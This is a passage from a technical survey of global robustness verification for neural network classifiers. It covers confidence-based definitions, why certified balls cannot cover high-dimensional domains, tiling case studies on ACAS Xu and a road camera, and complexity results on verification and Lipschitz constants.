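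The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues tests the centres of the regions that the verifier examines, looking for inputs that reach the threshold. It found such inputs for every benchmark except ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and notes that the proofs for ACAS Xu may therefore be vacuous. Finding one confident input is also not enough to show that the symmetric form is non-vacuous, because that form constrains nothing unless at least two classes can exceed the threshold. If the example's domain runs from −1 to 10, "minus" never exceeds 73%. At τ = 0.75 the symmetric form then holds for every ε, although many "plus" inputs are above the threshold.

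A better report would give the smallest threshold that works for a given ε, the share of test inputs above it in each class, and the accuracy on those inputs. Rescaling a two-class network's scores does not change these shares. For ε = 1.5, dividing the example's scores by 100 lowers the smallest asymmetric threshold from 0.818 to 0.504, but the inputs above it are still those with |x| > 1.5. The minimal globally robust bound should be reported with the same shares and accuracy, because a bound larger than any margin the network can reach covers no inputs.

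A network with an abstain label can satisfy the definition trivially by answering ⊥ everywhere, as Leino and colleagues point out. They therefore report certified accuracy, which counts an abstention as a failure. This measure excludes the trivial solution only if the code that computes it is sound. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which left its behaviour essentially unchanged. A bug in Leino and colleagues' code then made it compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small and report a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58 in ℓ2. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

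### What the definitions leave open

(ε, δ)-global robustness doesn't prevent the class from changing. Between 0.1 and −0.1, the example's score changes by only 0.2, but the prediction changes from "plus" to "minus". The definition also treats large changes that are harmless in a classifier as violations, such as a confident score becoming even higher. It is better suited to networks that output a quantity, such as a steering angle, because the size of the change matters there.

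The protection that the abstain-label and symmetric definitions give depends on how the rest of the system handles low-confidence predictions. If it acts on every prediction, an attacker can still move an input from 1.1 to −0.4 and change the decision. If it rejects low-confidence predictions, the attacker can still turn an answer into a refusal, which may be harmful in a system that has to act.

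Moving an input from rejected to accepted is more serious. Suppose the true input is −0.4 and its correct class is "minus". The system would reject it at τ = 0.75, but an attacker can move it to 1.1, where the system accepts "plus". The symmetric form allows this at ε = 1.5 because only one of the two inputs is confident. The dog-and-cat argument doesn't address this case, since it starts from an input that the network already classifies confidently. The asymmetric form rules out this attack, and so does the abstain rule with r = ε, because the system then answers only when the original classifier's class is certified not to change within ε.

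The definitions in this section also don't limit the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. In a calibrated network the two match, so that, for example, it is right on about 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 80% confidence. A network that satisfies the asymmetric form need not be calibrated and can be confidently wrong over large regions.

High confidence at one input also doesn't guarantee that the network is stable nearby. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small training loss at a point while its scores change arbitrarily fast around it, so confidence-based robustness has to be proved for each network.

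Like the definition of local robustness, these definitions do not use the correct label. Swapping the names "plus" and "minus" in the example leaves every entry in the first table unchanged but makes every correct prediction an error. Calzavara and colleagues call a classifier "robust" at an input only if it is both stable and correct there.

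## Why do certificates at many points not add up to a guarantee everywhere?

A verifier certifies one ball at a time, so one way to get a global guarantee is to cover the whole domain with certified balls. This is feasible for networks with a handful of inputs, and several groups have done something like it. But even a small image has thousands of inputs, and no computer could check enough balls to cover that domain. When the certificates concern the predicted class, unlimited computation wouldn't be enough, because the decision boundary must pass through some of the balls, and those can't be certified.

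### How many balls cover the domain?

Suppose we scale every input to lie between 0 and 1, so that the domain is the unit cube in d dimensions. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r is a box with sides of length 2r. The covering number, the smallest number of such balls that together contain the whole cube, is

⌈1/(2r)⌉ᵈ

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Write k for ⌈1/(2r)⌉. Along one axis, k intervals of length 2r cover the range from 0 to 1, and combining the intervals from all d axes gives kᵈ boxes that cover the cube.

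No smaller number works. Place k equally spaced points on each axis, from 0 to 1, and take all kᵈ combinations. The spacing is 1/(k − 1), which is more than 2r because k − 1 is less than 1/(2r). Any two of these combinations therefore differ by more than 2r in at least one coordinate, and no ball of radius r can contain both. Each needs a ball of its own. (If k = 1, one ball covers everything.)

| Domain | Inputs | Radius (ℓ∞) | Balls needed |
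|---|---|---|---|
| A controller with five inputs | 5 | 0.1 | 5⁵ = 3,125 |
| The same controller | 5 | 0.01 | 50⁵ = 312,500,000 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 5⁷⁸⁴, about 10⁵⁴⁸ |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 16³⁰⁷², about 10³⁶⁹⁹ |

Faster hardware would not make this practical, since a computer a million times faster would only lower the exponent from 3,699 to 3,693. If a verifier certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 8/255, the certified balls would together fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰ of the input cube.

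For ℓ2 balls there is no such simple formula, but volume gives a lower limit. A ball of radius R in d dimensions has volume

π^(d/2) · Rᵈ / Γ(d/2 + 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial: Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole n. The cube has volume 1, so a cover needs at least one divided by this volume. The factorial in the denominator eventually outgrows everything else. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, put the volume of a ball with radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions at about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁵. They also measured the balls that randomized smoothing certifies. This method classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common class. On CIFAR-10 the median certified ball had a volume of 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.5, so a cover would need at least 10⁴³⁷⁷ balls of that size.

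All these counts use a single fixed radius. Where a network is stable over a large area, one big box can replace many small ones. In the toy network, the box with x₁ ≥ 0.63 covers 37% of the unit square and lies entirely in the class "high". Branch and bound exploits this, but larger boxes are harder to verify. The boxes also have to be small near the decision boundary.

### Covering everything forces a single class

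If finitely many closed balls cover a connected domain, and the classifier assigns one class throughout each ball, then it assigns the same class everywhere in the domain. A ball is closed if it includes its surface, as every ε-ball here does.

To prove this, let A be the union of all the balls of some class a, and let B be the union of all the other balls. No input lies in both sets, because it would then have two classes. Each set is closed, because it is a union of finitely many closed balls, so every point in one set is a positive distance from the other. A connected domain cannot be divided into two non-empty sets in this way, so B is empty.

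The earlier proof that only a constant classifier can be robust everywhere relied on a radius ε around every input. This proof works even if the certified regions only touch, as adjacent boxes in a grid do. Each input on the wall between two boxes has only one class, so both boxes must have the same class.

A classifier with two classes will therefore always leave some boxes uncertified, however many boxes we use and however good the verifier is. In a 10 × 10 grid over the toy network's unit square, the decision boundary passes through 14 of the 100 cells. In a 50 × 50 grid, it passes through 69 of 2,500. The share of uncertifiable cells falls from 14% to under 3%, but their number grows. In d dimensions, doubling the number of cells per axis multiplies the number of boundary cells by about 2^(d−1), which is 16 for five inputs.

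The proof works only for finitely many closed balls. With infinitely many, we could cover everything except the boundary by using ever smaller balls near it, but no verifier would finish. The proof also doesn't apply to cells that leave out part of their surface. A decision tree, for example, divides its whole domain into finitely many boxes with one class in each, and inputs exactly at a threshold belong to the box on one side only. Two inputs just either side of a threshold can still have different classes, so even a complete tiling with class certificates doesn't guarantee global robustness.

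### Pairs that straddle two cells

(ε, δ)-global robustness avoids this obstacle, but a tiling proves it only if the verifier also handles pairs of inputs in different cells.

Consider a score that is 0 up to x = 0.9, rises steadily to 2 at x = 1.1, and stays there. We divide the domain into the cells [0, 1] and [1, 2], and a verifier finds that the score varies by 1 within each. The network is still not (0.2, 1)-globally robust, because the inputs 0.9 and 1.1 are 0.2 apart and their scores differ by 2. These inputs lie in different cells, so neither check compares them.

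Widening the cells fixes this. For each cell C, let C⁺ be the set of all inputs in the domain within ε of C. The verifier then shows, for every cell and every class i, that

|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)| ≤ δ  for every x in C and every y in C⁺

This establishes (ε, δ)-global robustness, because any x lies in some cell C, and any y within ε of x lies in the corresponding C⁺. If a score lies in [l, u] over the cell and in [L, U] over the widened cell, the scores at x and y differ by at most the larger of U − l and u − L. The verifier doesn't have to analyse the widened cells separately, since it can take L as the lowest lower bound and U as the highest upper bound among the cells that C⁺ touches.

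Scores in each cell have to be compared with scores in the widened cell. Suppose a score is x and the cells have width s. The score varies by s + 2ε over the widened cell, which stays above 2ε however small the cells are. Comparing the cell with its widened version gives s + ε, which approaches the true maximum change, ε, as the cells shrink. In principle, then, tiling can prove (ε, δ)-global robustness for any δ above the true maximum change, and the only remaining obstacle is the number of cells.

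A cruder bound holds without any widening. Suppose every score varies by at most δ within each cell and ε is no larger than the width of a cell. Then two inputs within ε of each other lie in the same cell or in two cells that touch. Touching cells share a point, and each score changes by at most δ between either input and that point, so the network is (ε, 2δ)-globally robust. In the example, this gives a bound of 2, which is exact.

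Widening also works for the asymmetric confidence-based definition. Each cell must then either have confidence no higher than τ throughout or have the same class throughout the widened cell. For the classifier with scores x and 0, with τ = 0.75 and ε = 1, confidence exceeds 75% only when |x| is above about 1.0986, so cells narrower than 0.0986 are narrow enough to meet these conditions. Cells around the decision boundary meet the first, and any cell that contains a confident input meets the second because it stays on one side of 0 after widening.

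### What certified test points leave open

Balls around test inputs leave nearly all the domain uncovered, and the certificates put no limit on what the network does in the gaps.

The toy network shows this. It is robust at (0.8, 0.3) with ε = 0.1. Now change the score of the class "low" from 1.25 to

1.25 + 100 · ReLU(0.02 − |x₁ − 0.95| − |x₂ − 0.1|)

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the change adds five neurons. At (0.95, 0.1) the "low" score becomes 3.25, while the "high" score is 1.9, so the prediction flips. At points more than 0.02 away, measured as the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, the network's outputs are unchanged. The certificate at (0.8, 0.3) is still valid, and so is every other certificate whose ball avoids this small patch. The same construction works in 3,072 dimensions with 6,145 extra neurons. A finite set of certificates can therefore rule out such a patch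 only in places its balls cover.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly this patch, but trained networks do misbehave between their training points. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained networks on a table of turning advice for small drones, with more than 810,000 grid points per network. They considered certifying a ball around each point of a fine grid, with each ball large enough to reach the next point, but named the number of points and the decision boundaries as difficulties. Instead, they grouped neighbouring points with the same advisory into boxes, typically about 70,000 per network, so that one verifier query could cover many points.

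Each box is the smallest that contains its points, which leaves uncovered strips between boxes with different advisories. Neighbouring grid values for the two input angles are 9° apart, so the strips can be 9° wide in those dimensions. The decision boundaries are meant to fall in the strips, but the grouping also leaves out some regions where no boundary should be. Irfan and colleagues sampled about 1% of the boxes, 36,375 from 45 networks. They found adversarial examples in every network, even though the boxes were drawn to avoid the boundaries. When a box contained an adversarial example, they kept splitting it to measure how much of its volume was robust. The median network was robust on 99.66% of the volume examined, and the worst on 67.03%. Checking every box one after another would take roughly a year and a half at the mean solving time of 14 seconds.

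Earlier work on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for larger unmanned aircraft, covered still less. *DeepSafe* (2017) sorted 2,662,704 labelled inputs of one network into 7,246 clusters and ran a verifier on the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) presents safety proofs for 177 regions. The proofs rule out every wrong advisory in 125 of these regions and only particular wrong advisories in the other 52. These counts don't measure what share of the input space is safe, since the regions differ in size.

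Izza and Marques-Silva point out that treating test points as representative of the inputs met in use also rests on two assumptions. The distribution inferred from the data must capture the possible inputs, and the sampling must be rigorous enough. Statistics can help with the second assumption by extending test results to new inputs from the same distribution, but not with the first, especially if an attacker chooses the inputs.

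### Does it help that real data fill little of the cube?

Most points in the CIFAR-10 cube look like coloured noise. Many researchers believe that real images lie on or near a set of much lower dimension, which is called the manifold hypothesis. If that set has dimension k, the number of balls of radius r needed to cover it grows roughly like (1/(2r))ᵏ, so the exponent is k instead of 3,072, the number of pixel values. With r = 0.1, covering the set takes about 3,000 balls if k = 5 and about 10¹⁴ if k = 20.

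To use this argument we would have to know k. Pfrommer and colleagues found that 620 principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, account for 99% of the variance in CIFAR-10. Dividing each component into only two intervals would give 2⁶²⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁸⁷. A curved set could have far fewer dimensions than this flat approximation, but we would then need a description of it that a verifier can work with, and a collection of sample images doesn't provide one.

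We would also have to know how far inputs can stray from the low-dimensional set, since an attacker has no reason to stay on it. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers using only the directions that carry the last 1% of the variance. These attacks succeeded about as often as ordinary ones once the allowed ℓ∞ change was roughly four times as large, and people could still easily recognise the images. A proof that covers only the low-dimensional set would miss such attacks. Widening the set by ε in every direction would include them, but each cell would then extend in all 3,072 dimensions.

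Their remedy is to make the network first project each image onto 450 principal components, so changes in any other direction have no effect on the output. The median volume of the certified regions grew from 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ to at least 10⁻³¹⁷⁵, and accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8%. However, 450 dimensions are still far too many to cover with certified regions.

A deployed system would need a way to tell whether a new input belongs to the covered set, because the guarantee applies only to that set. Izza and Marques-Silva suggested stating explicitly which inputs are impossible, and wrote that robustness research had not yet done this. One case study comes close to doing so, because its images depend on two known quantities.

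### Domains that researchers have tiled

The case study in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) concerns a camera above a road. MathWorks' MATLAB example *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* tiles the full input range of an ACAS Xu network. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) rounds the inputs of similar networks to a finite grid. Irfan and colleagues also tiled the states of a whole encounter between two aircraft.

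| Work | What the cells cover | Cells | Time | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathWorks | All five inputs of one ACAS Xu network | 248,832 | 16 seconds | 64.5% of cells |
| Irfan and colleagues | Relative position and heading of two aircraft | 34.6 million | About 4 hours per network | None, for fixed speeds and exact turns |
| Yang and Rinard | Sideways position and angle of a camera | 960,000 | 15 hours on 40 processors | None, but the error bound reaches 15.8% of the range |
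| Jia and Rinard | Five inputs, rounded to grid values | 860,672 | Under 1 second | None, for the rounded network |

### Collision avoidance, cell by cell

ACAS Xu originally chose its advisories from a lookup table of about two gigabytes, and engineers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

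MathWorks divides each of the five ranges into 12 parts, so a cell spans about 5,000 feet of distance and 30° of each angle. Its verifier proved that the network's output class is constant in 88,334 cells. The advisory in all of them was "clear of conflict", so the verifier certified no cell where the advisory was to turn. The remaining 160,498 cells include some that the decision boundary crosses and others where the verifier's bounds were too loose, and the result doesn't distinguish between them. Finer cells would help only with the second kind.

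MathWorks also bounds how much the scores vary in each cell, and correctly notes that pairs of inputs that straddle a cell wall need separate treatment. It proposes repeating the tiling on 32 grids, each shifted by half a cell along a different selection of the five axes. Any two inputs less than half a cell apart along every axis then share a cell in at least one grid. This works because, along each axis, the original walls and the shifted walls are at least half a cell apart, so two inputs closer than that can't have both kinds of wall between them. Choosing, for each axis, a position that leaves no wall between the inputs gives one of the 2⁵ = 32 grids.

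The published code, however, shifts the grids by a whole cell, so they match the original grid except for a missing outer layer. The run took 481 seconds and checked 6.4 million boxes, but tested no new pairs. It returned the same largest variation as the first tiling, about 205,600. Doubling this figure still gives a valid bound of about 411,000 for inputs up to one cell apart. MathWorks leaves the user to decide whether even the smaller figure is acceptable.

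A system can also be built to handle the cells that remain unproved. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid in which a verifier compares the network with the lookup table box by box, and the system stores the boxes where it can't rely on the network. In flight, the system uses the table for inputs in those boxes and the network for all others. The decision boundary is then no longer an obstacle, but the system has to keep part of the table.

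Irfan and colleagues verified a different property instead. An aircraft that switches from a weak to a strong turn at a decision boundary isn't necessarily in danger, so they asked whether the aircraft could ever come too close to another. For each cell, they computed every advisory the network might give there. They then used the equations of motion to find every cell the two aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until the aircraft were at the same altitude. A cell on a decision boundary adds several advisories to the analysis but doesn't by itself make the proof fail.

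The analysis was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but with five times as many it guaranteed a horizontal separation of 1,000 feet, twice the required minimum of 500. The proof assumes that both aircraft keep fixed speeds, that the intruder doesn't turn, and that the drone turns at exactly the advised rate. When Irfan and colleagues let every turn rate vary by 0.2° per second, they could guarantee only 475 feet, below the minimum. The shortfall may come from approximations in the method, since the original table did worse under the same analysis.

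Other attempts to verify ACAS Xu itself were less successful. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) divided the starting states uniformly and did not reach a complete proof. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran rounded the system's states to a grid and refined the grid whenever the proof failed. They eventually found collisions that also occur in the original, unrounded system. A cell that has not been proved safe may therefore contain a real failure, and refining the grid is one way to check.

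### A camera above a road

Yang and Rinard's network takes a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels and estimates the camera's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. Splitting each pixel's range in two would divide the image space into 2¹⁰²⁴ boxes, or about 10³⁰⁸. But the scene is a simple simulated road, so the camera's distance and angle determine the image. Yang and Rinard divide the possible distances and angles into a grid with steps of 0.1 length units (one unit is about 5 cm) and 0.1 degrees. For each cell, they calculate the range of values that every pixel can take, which gives a box in the image space that contains all the images from that cell. They then solve four optimisation problems per box to find the highest and lowest value of each estimate.

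Knowing the true position for every cell makes it possible to bound the network's error as well as its stability. Over the whole range of 80 length units, the position error never exceeds 12.66 units and the angle error never exceeds 7.13°. For 99% of camera positions and angles, the position error is below 2.65 units. Sampling found actual errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08°, so most of the large bounds reflect real mistakes by the network.

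An error bound applies to one input at a time, so no straddling pairs arise. It also implies a bound on pairs: if two camera positions are at most ε apart, the network's estimates of them differ by at most ε + 25.32, where ε bounds the true difference and 25.32 bounds the two estimates' combined error.

The study also found that finer cells always gave tighter bounds, but the total solving time was lowest with a step of about 0.2. Smaller steps created more problems to solve, and larger steps left many more unstable ReLUs in each problem.

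The argument that data lie near a low-dimensional set is strongest here, since the set is known exactly. Even so, Yang and Rinard know of no efficient way to check whether a given image could have come from their camera. They can check whether it falls inside one of the boxes. If it does, the network's output is close to the correct estimate for some image in that box. A scratched lens or a shadow on the road may produce an image outside every box, which the proof doesn't cover.

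### Rounding the inputs

Jia and Rinard add a layer in front of the network that rounds each input to the nearest value in the lookup table. The network receives only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 different inputs, so a program can run it on all of them. This took 0.384 seconds for a small network and 0.866 seconds for a larger one. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal computation, took 171 seconds to check a single safety property of the larger network. Enumeration is also exact. If the program runs the same code as the aircraft, rounding errors in the arithmetic can't invalidate the result.

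The rounded network also tiles the whole domain with cells of constant class. Like a decision tree, it avoids the impossibility result because each wall belongs to only one of the cells beside it, and its class can change there. Jia and Rinard check properties of single inputs, but the stored scores would also be enough to decide (ε, δ)-global robustness. If ε is smaller than the narrowest cell, two inputs within ε of each other lie in the same cell or in cells that touch. Each cell touches at most 242 others, so about 104 million comparisons would give the exact δ. This δ would be the same for every such ε, however small, because the scores jump at the walls.

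Rounding is acceptable here because Jia and Rinard cite simulations in which looking up the nearest table entry already gives effective advice. They recommend the method only where an application tolerates rounding and the grid is small enough to enumerate. If CIFAR-10 images were rounded to two levels per value, there would still be 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, possible images.

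## Is global robustness harder to check than local robustness?

For ReLU networks under the ℓ∞ norm, checking (ε, δ)-global robustness is in the same worst-case complexity class as checking local robustness, but global checks take far longer in practice. The complexity class ignores differences that greatly affect a verifier's running time, such as a network twice the size or an input region that covers the whole domain instead of a small box.

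### NP and co-NP

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the time needed to answer them grows with the length of the question's description. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.

The standard example is 3-SAT, which concerns logical formulas such as "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c)". Each bracket is a clause that joins three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Checking a proposed choice is quick, so 3-SAT is in NP.

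A question is in co-NP if its "no" answers have short proofs. Whether a formula has no solution is a co-NP question, because any solution proves that the answer is "no". A question is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. 3-SAT is NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or co-NP-complete question, and most researchers believe that none exists.

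### A short proof that a network is not robust

A counterexample refutes robustness, which suggests that checking robustness is in co-NP, but the coordinates of a counterexample might need very many digits. Wurm instead uses a proof of non-robustness that lists whether each ReLU is active and names one output condition that fails. Once the list is fixed, every neuron is a linear function of the input. Checking whether some input matches the list and violates the condition then means solving a linear program, a system of linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time.

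For global robustness the list covers two copies of the network, and the linear program looks for two inputs at once. Take the toy network over the unit square with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.15. A proof that it is not globally robust could list all four ReLUs, two per copy, as active. Both copies then compute twice their first coordinate, so the linear program needs x and y in the square with

x₁ ≥ x₂,  y₁ ≥ y₂,  |x₁ − y₁| ≤ 0.1,  |x₂ − y₂| ≤ 0.1,  2x₁ − 2y₁ > 0.15

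One solution is x = (0.8, 0.3) and y = (0.7, 0.3), where the scores are 1.6 and 1.4. With δ = 0.2 the network is robust, and proving this the same way requires ruling out every list. Two copies of two ReLUs give 16 lists, and two copies of n ReLUs give 2²ⁿ.

The same kind of proof works for Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's minimal globally robust bound, because a margin is also linear once the list is fixed.

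### Turning a formula into a network

To show that the problem is also co-NP-hard, Wurm converts any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network that violates a certain robustness condition exactly when the formula has a solution. The network has one input per variable. It first clamps each input to the range from 0 to 1, and then computes two numbers from the clamped value a:

"true" value = 2 · ReLU(a − ½),  "false" value = 2 · ReLU(½ − a)

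At most one of them is positive. Each clause adds the values for its variables and negated variables and caps the sum at 1. The network outputs the total over all clauses.

For the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c)", the outputs include these:

| Input (a, b, c) | First clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
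| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The input (1, 0, 0) represents the assignment where a is true and b and c are false. This assignment satisfies the formula, so the output reaches 2, the number of clauses. With δ = 1.5, the network is not globally robust, because its outputs at (½, ½, ½), the centre, and (1, 0, 0) differ by 2.

The formula "(a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a)" has no solution. The values for a and not a are never both positive, so one clause is always 0 and the output stays between 0 and 1. No two outputs differ by more than 1.5, so the network is robust. With n clauses, the output reaches n if there is a solution and never exceeds n − 1 if there is none, so δ = n − ½ separates the two cases. A polynomial-time check for global robustness would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

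Wurm states the result for ε = ∞, where any two inputs count as neighbours. But the centre and a solution are only ½ apart in ℓ∞, so the result also holds for any ε of ½ or more (or above ½ under Wurm's definition, which uses a strict inequality). The problem is in fact hard for every fixed ε above 0, because multiplying each input's offset from ½ by 1/(2ε) before the first layer puts the centre and the solution at distance ε.

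The same network shows that a local check is just as hard. Suppose we add a second class with a constant score of n − ½. The centre then belongs to this class, and the class changes somewhere in the box of radius ½ around the centre exactly when the formula has a solution. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had already proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether some input satisfies given linear conditions on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete.

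### Rewriting a global query as a local one

Since both problems are co-NP-complete, a program can translate either one into the other. Wurm's translation from global to local first builds a larger network with twice as many inputs. Half of them form an input x, and the other half, s, encode a shift. The larger network clamps each sᵢ to the range from 0 to 1 and computes

rᵢ = 2ε · (clamp(sᵢ) − ½)

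which lies between −ε and ε. (The published formula has ε in place of 2ε, which would cover only half the allowed distance.) It then runs the original network at x and at x + r, and outputs how far each score difference exceeds δ, or 0 if it doesn't. This larger network outputs 0 everywhere exactly when the original is (ε, δ)-globally robust.

The second step adds a class with a constant score of 0. If the larger network is 0 everywhere, no other class ever beats the constant one, so checking this is a local robustness query with an infinite radius. For the toy network with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.15, the input x = (0.7, 0.3) with s = (1, ½) produces the shift (0.1, 0). The scores differ by 0.2, which exceeds δ by 0.05, so another class beats the constant one.

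On a box-shaped domain, a finite radius is enough. If the network clamps both x and x + r to the unit cube, which never moves them farther apart, a ball of radius ½ around the centre of the larger cube includes every case. Any complete local verifier can therefore answer global queries in principle, but the region it has to check is as large as the whole domain.

### Where the extra cost comes from

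In 2017, Katz and colleagues reported that their solver, Reluplex, could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. They gave two reasons for the gap. To check global robustness, Reluplex had to handle two copies of the network, which doubles the variables and the ReLUs, and the wider domain left fewer ReLUs fixed. Newer tools can verify both properties on larger networks.

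Doubling the network squares the worst-case number of cases, although the doubling is negligible in polynomial-time theory. A network with 20 ReLUs has about a million combinations of active and inactive units, and two copies of it have about a trillion.

The effect of the domain is often larger, because verifiers rarely come near the worst case on small regions. In the Reluplex experiments on a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed the state of all the others. How well this works depends on the size of the region. At one of the five points Katz and colleagues tested, proving local robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for 0.1.

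For example, in the toy network with ε = 0.1, the second ReLU is unstable in a local query only if the centre of the box satisfies |x₁ − x₂| < 0.2, which is true for 36% of centres in the unit square. In a global query, it is always unstable in both copies of the network.

Katz and colleagues suggested dividing the domain into parts and giving each part to a different computer, but the number of parts grows quickly with the number of inputs.

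### Does a small number of inputs make it easy?

The 3-SAT network needs one input for every variable, so the problem might be hard only for networks with many inputs. Collision-avoidance networks have five inputs. With so few inputs, an algorithm doesn't need to consider every list of active ReLUs, because most lists match no input. For example, in a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, each ReLU switches along a straight line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) lists.

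Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an algorithm that goes through these regions layer by layer and solves linear programs in each. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most n neurons per hidden layer, it takes time

n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N)

where N is the length of the network's description and poly(N) is some polynomial in N. A global query has 2d inputs, so the exponent doubles. For the network with 100 ReLUs, the algorithm would have to consider up to 5,051², or about 25.5 million, pairs of regions.

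This is polynomial for any fixed d, but the power of n grows with d. A much better algorithm would take time like 2^d · N³, where d affects only the factor in front. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is not one of them if the exponential time hypothesis holds. This is the unproved but widely used assumption that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), that is, with an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Under this assumption, no verification algorithm runs in time ρ(d) · N^o(d), for any function ρ. The exponent of N must grow in proportion to d, so listing all the regions is close to the best possible approach for networks of fixed depth.

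Their proof encodes the problem of deciding whether a graph, whose nodes each have one of k colours, contains k nodes, one of each colour, that all have edges to one another. The network has only k inputs, however large the graph is. Each node has a whole-number label, and the network adds a narrow spike of height 1 wherever input c equals the label of a node with colour c. The labels come from a Sidon set, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which every pair has a different sum. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies a pair of nodes, and the network adds another spike of height 1 if those two nodes share an edge. For three colours, the maximum output is 6 (3 for the nodes and 3 for the edges) if the graph contains the required triangle, and at most 5 otherwise.

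Froese and colleagues state their theorem for the question of whether a network's output is ever positive, but the same network extends it to global robustness. The node spikes extend ⅛ to each side and the edge spikes ¼, so if we increase every input by ⅛ from the point that encodes a triangle, all six spikes drop to 0. With ε = ⅛ and δ = 5.5, the network is therefore globally robust exactly when the graph has no such triangle. The bound on running time thus applies to global checks too, even with a single hidden layer.

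Verification is harder still for deeper networks. Froese and colleagues show that for ℓ layers the problem is at least as hard as those at level ℓ − 1 of the W-hierarchy, a sequence of classes that researchers believe are not fixed-parameter tractable. If the number of layers is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even for networks with one input. A low-dimensional description of the data would reduce the exponent, but these results imply that the exponent would still grow with the dimension of that description.

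### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

An alternative to checking pairs of inputs is to compute the network's global Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard under ℓ2, according to an earlier proof cited by Jordan and Dimakis (2020) in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*. They prove that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

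Froese and colleagues go further, showing that for networks with at least two hidden layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any constant factor is NP-hard. A network has Lipschitz constant 0 exactly when its output never changes, so such an estimate would be 0 for a constant network and positive for any other. It would therefore decide whether the network is constant, which is already NP-hard. Approximating the smallest δ for a given ε is NP-hard for the same reason, since by the chain argument a network on a connected domain has δ = 0 only if it is constant.

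Wurm also claims to prove, using the 3-SAT network, that checking a given Lipschitz constant is co-NP-hard, but the proof wrongly assumes that the output rises at a constant rate between the centre and the corners. For the unsolvable formula "(a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a)", the proof requires the output to rise by at most 3 per unit of distance from the centre, but it rises from 0 to 1 as a goes from ½ to ⅔, a rate of 6. Replacing the sum in each clause with a maximum, which ReLUs can also compute, repairs the argument. Every clause then rises at a rate of at most 2, so the Lipschitz constant is 2n if the formula has a solution and at most 2(n − 1) otherwise.

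Upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant are still easy to compute, for example by multiplying bounds for each layer. But no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound close to the true value for every network. The problem is easier for some architectures. Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the ℓ1 Lipschitz constant of input-convex networks, whose weights are constrained so that the output is a convex function of the input.

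Local robustness is also hard to approximate. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest change that breaks a network's robustness within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of hidden neurons.

### Other norms and activation functions

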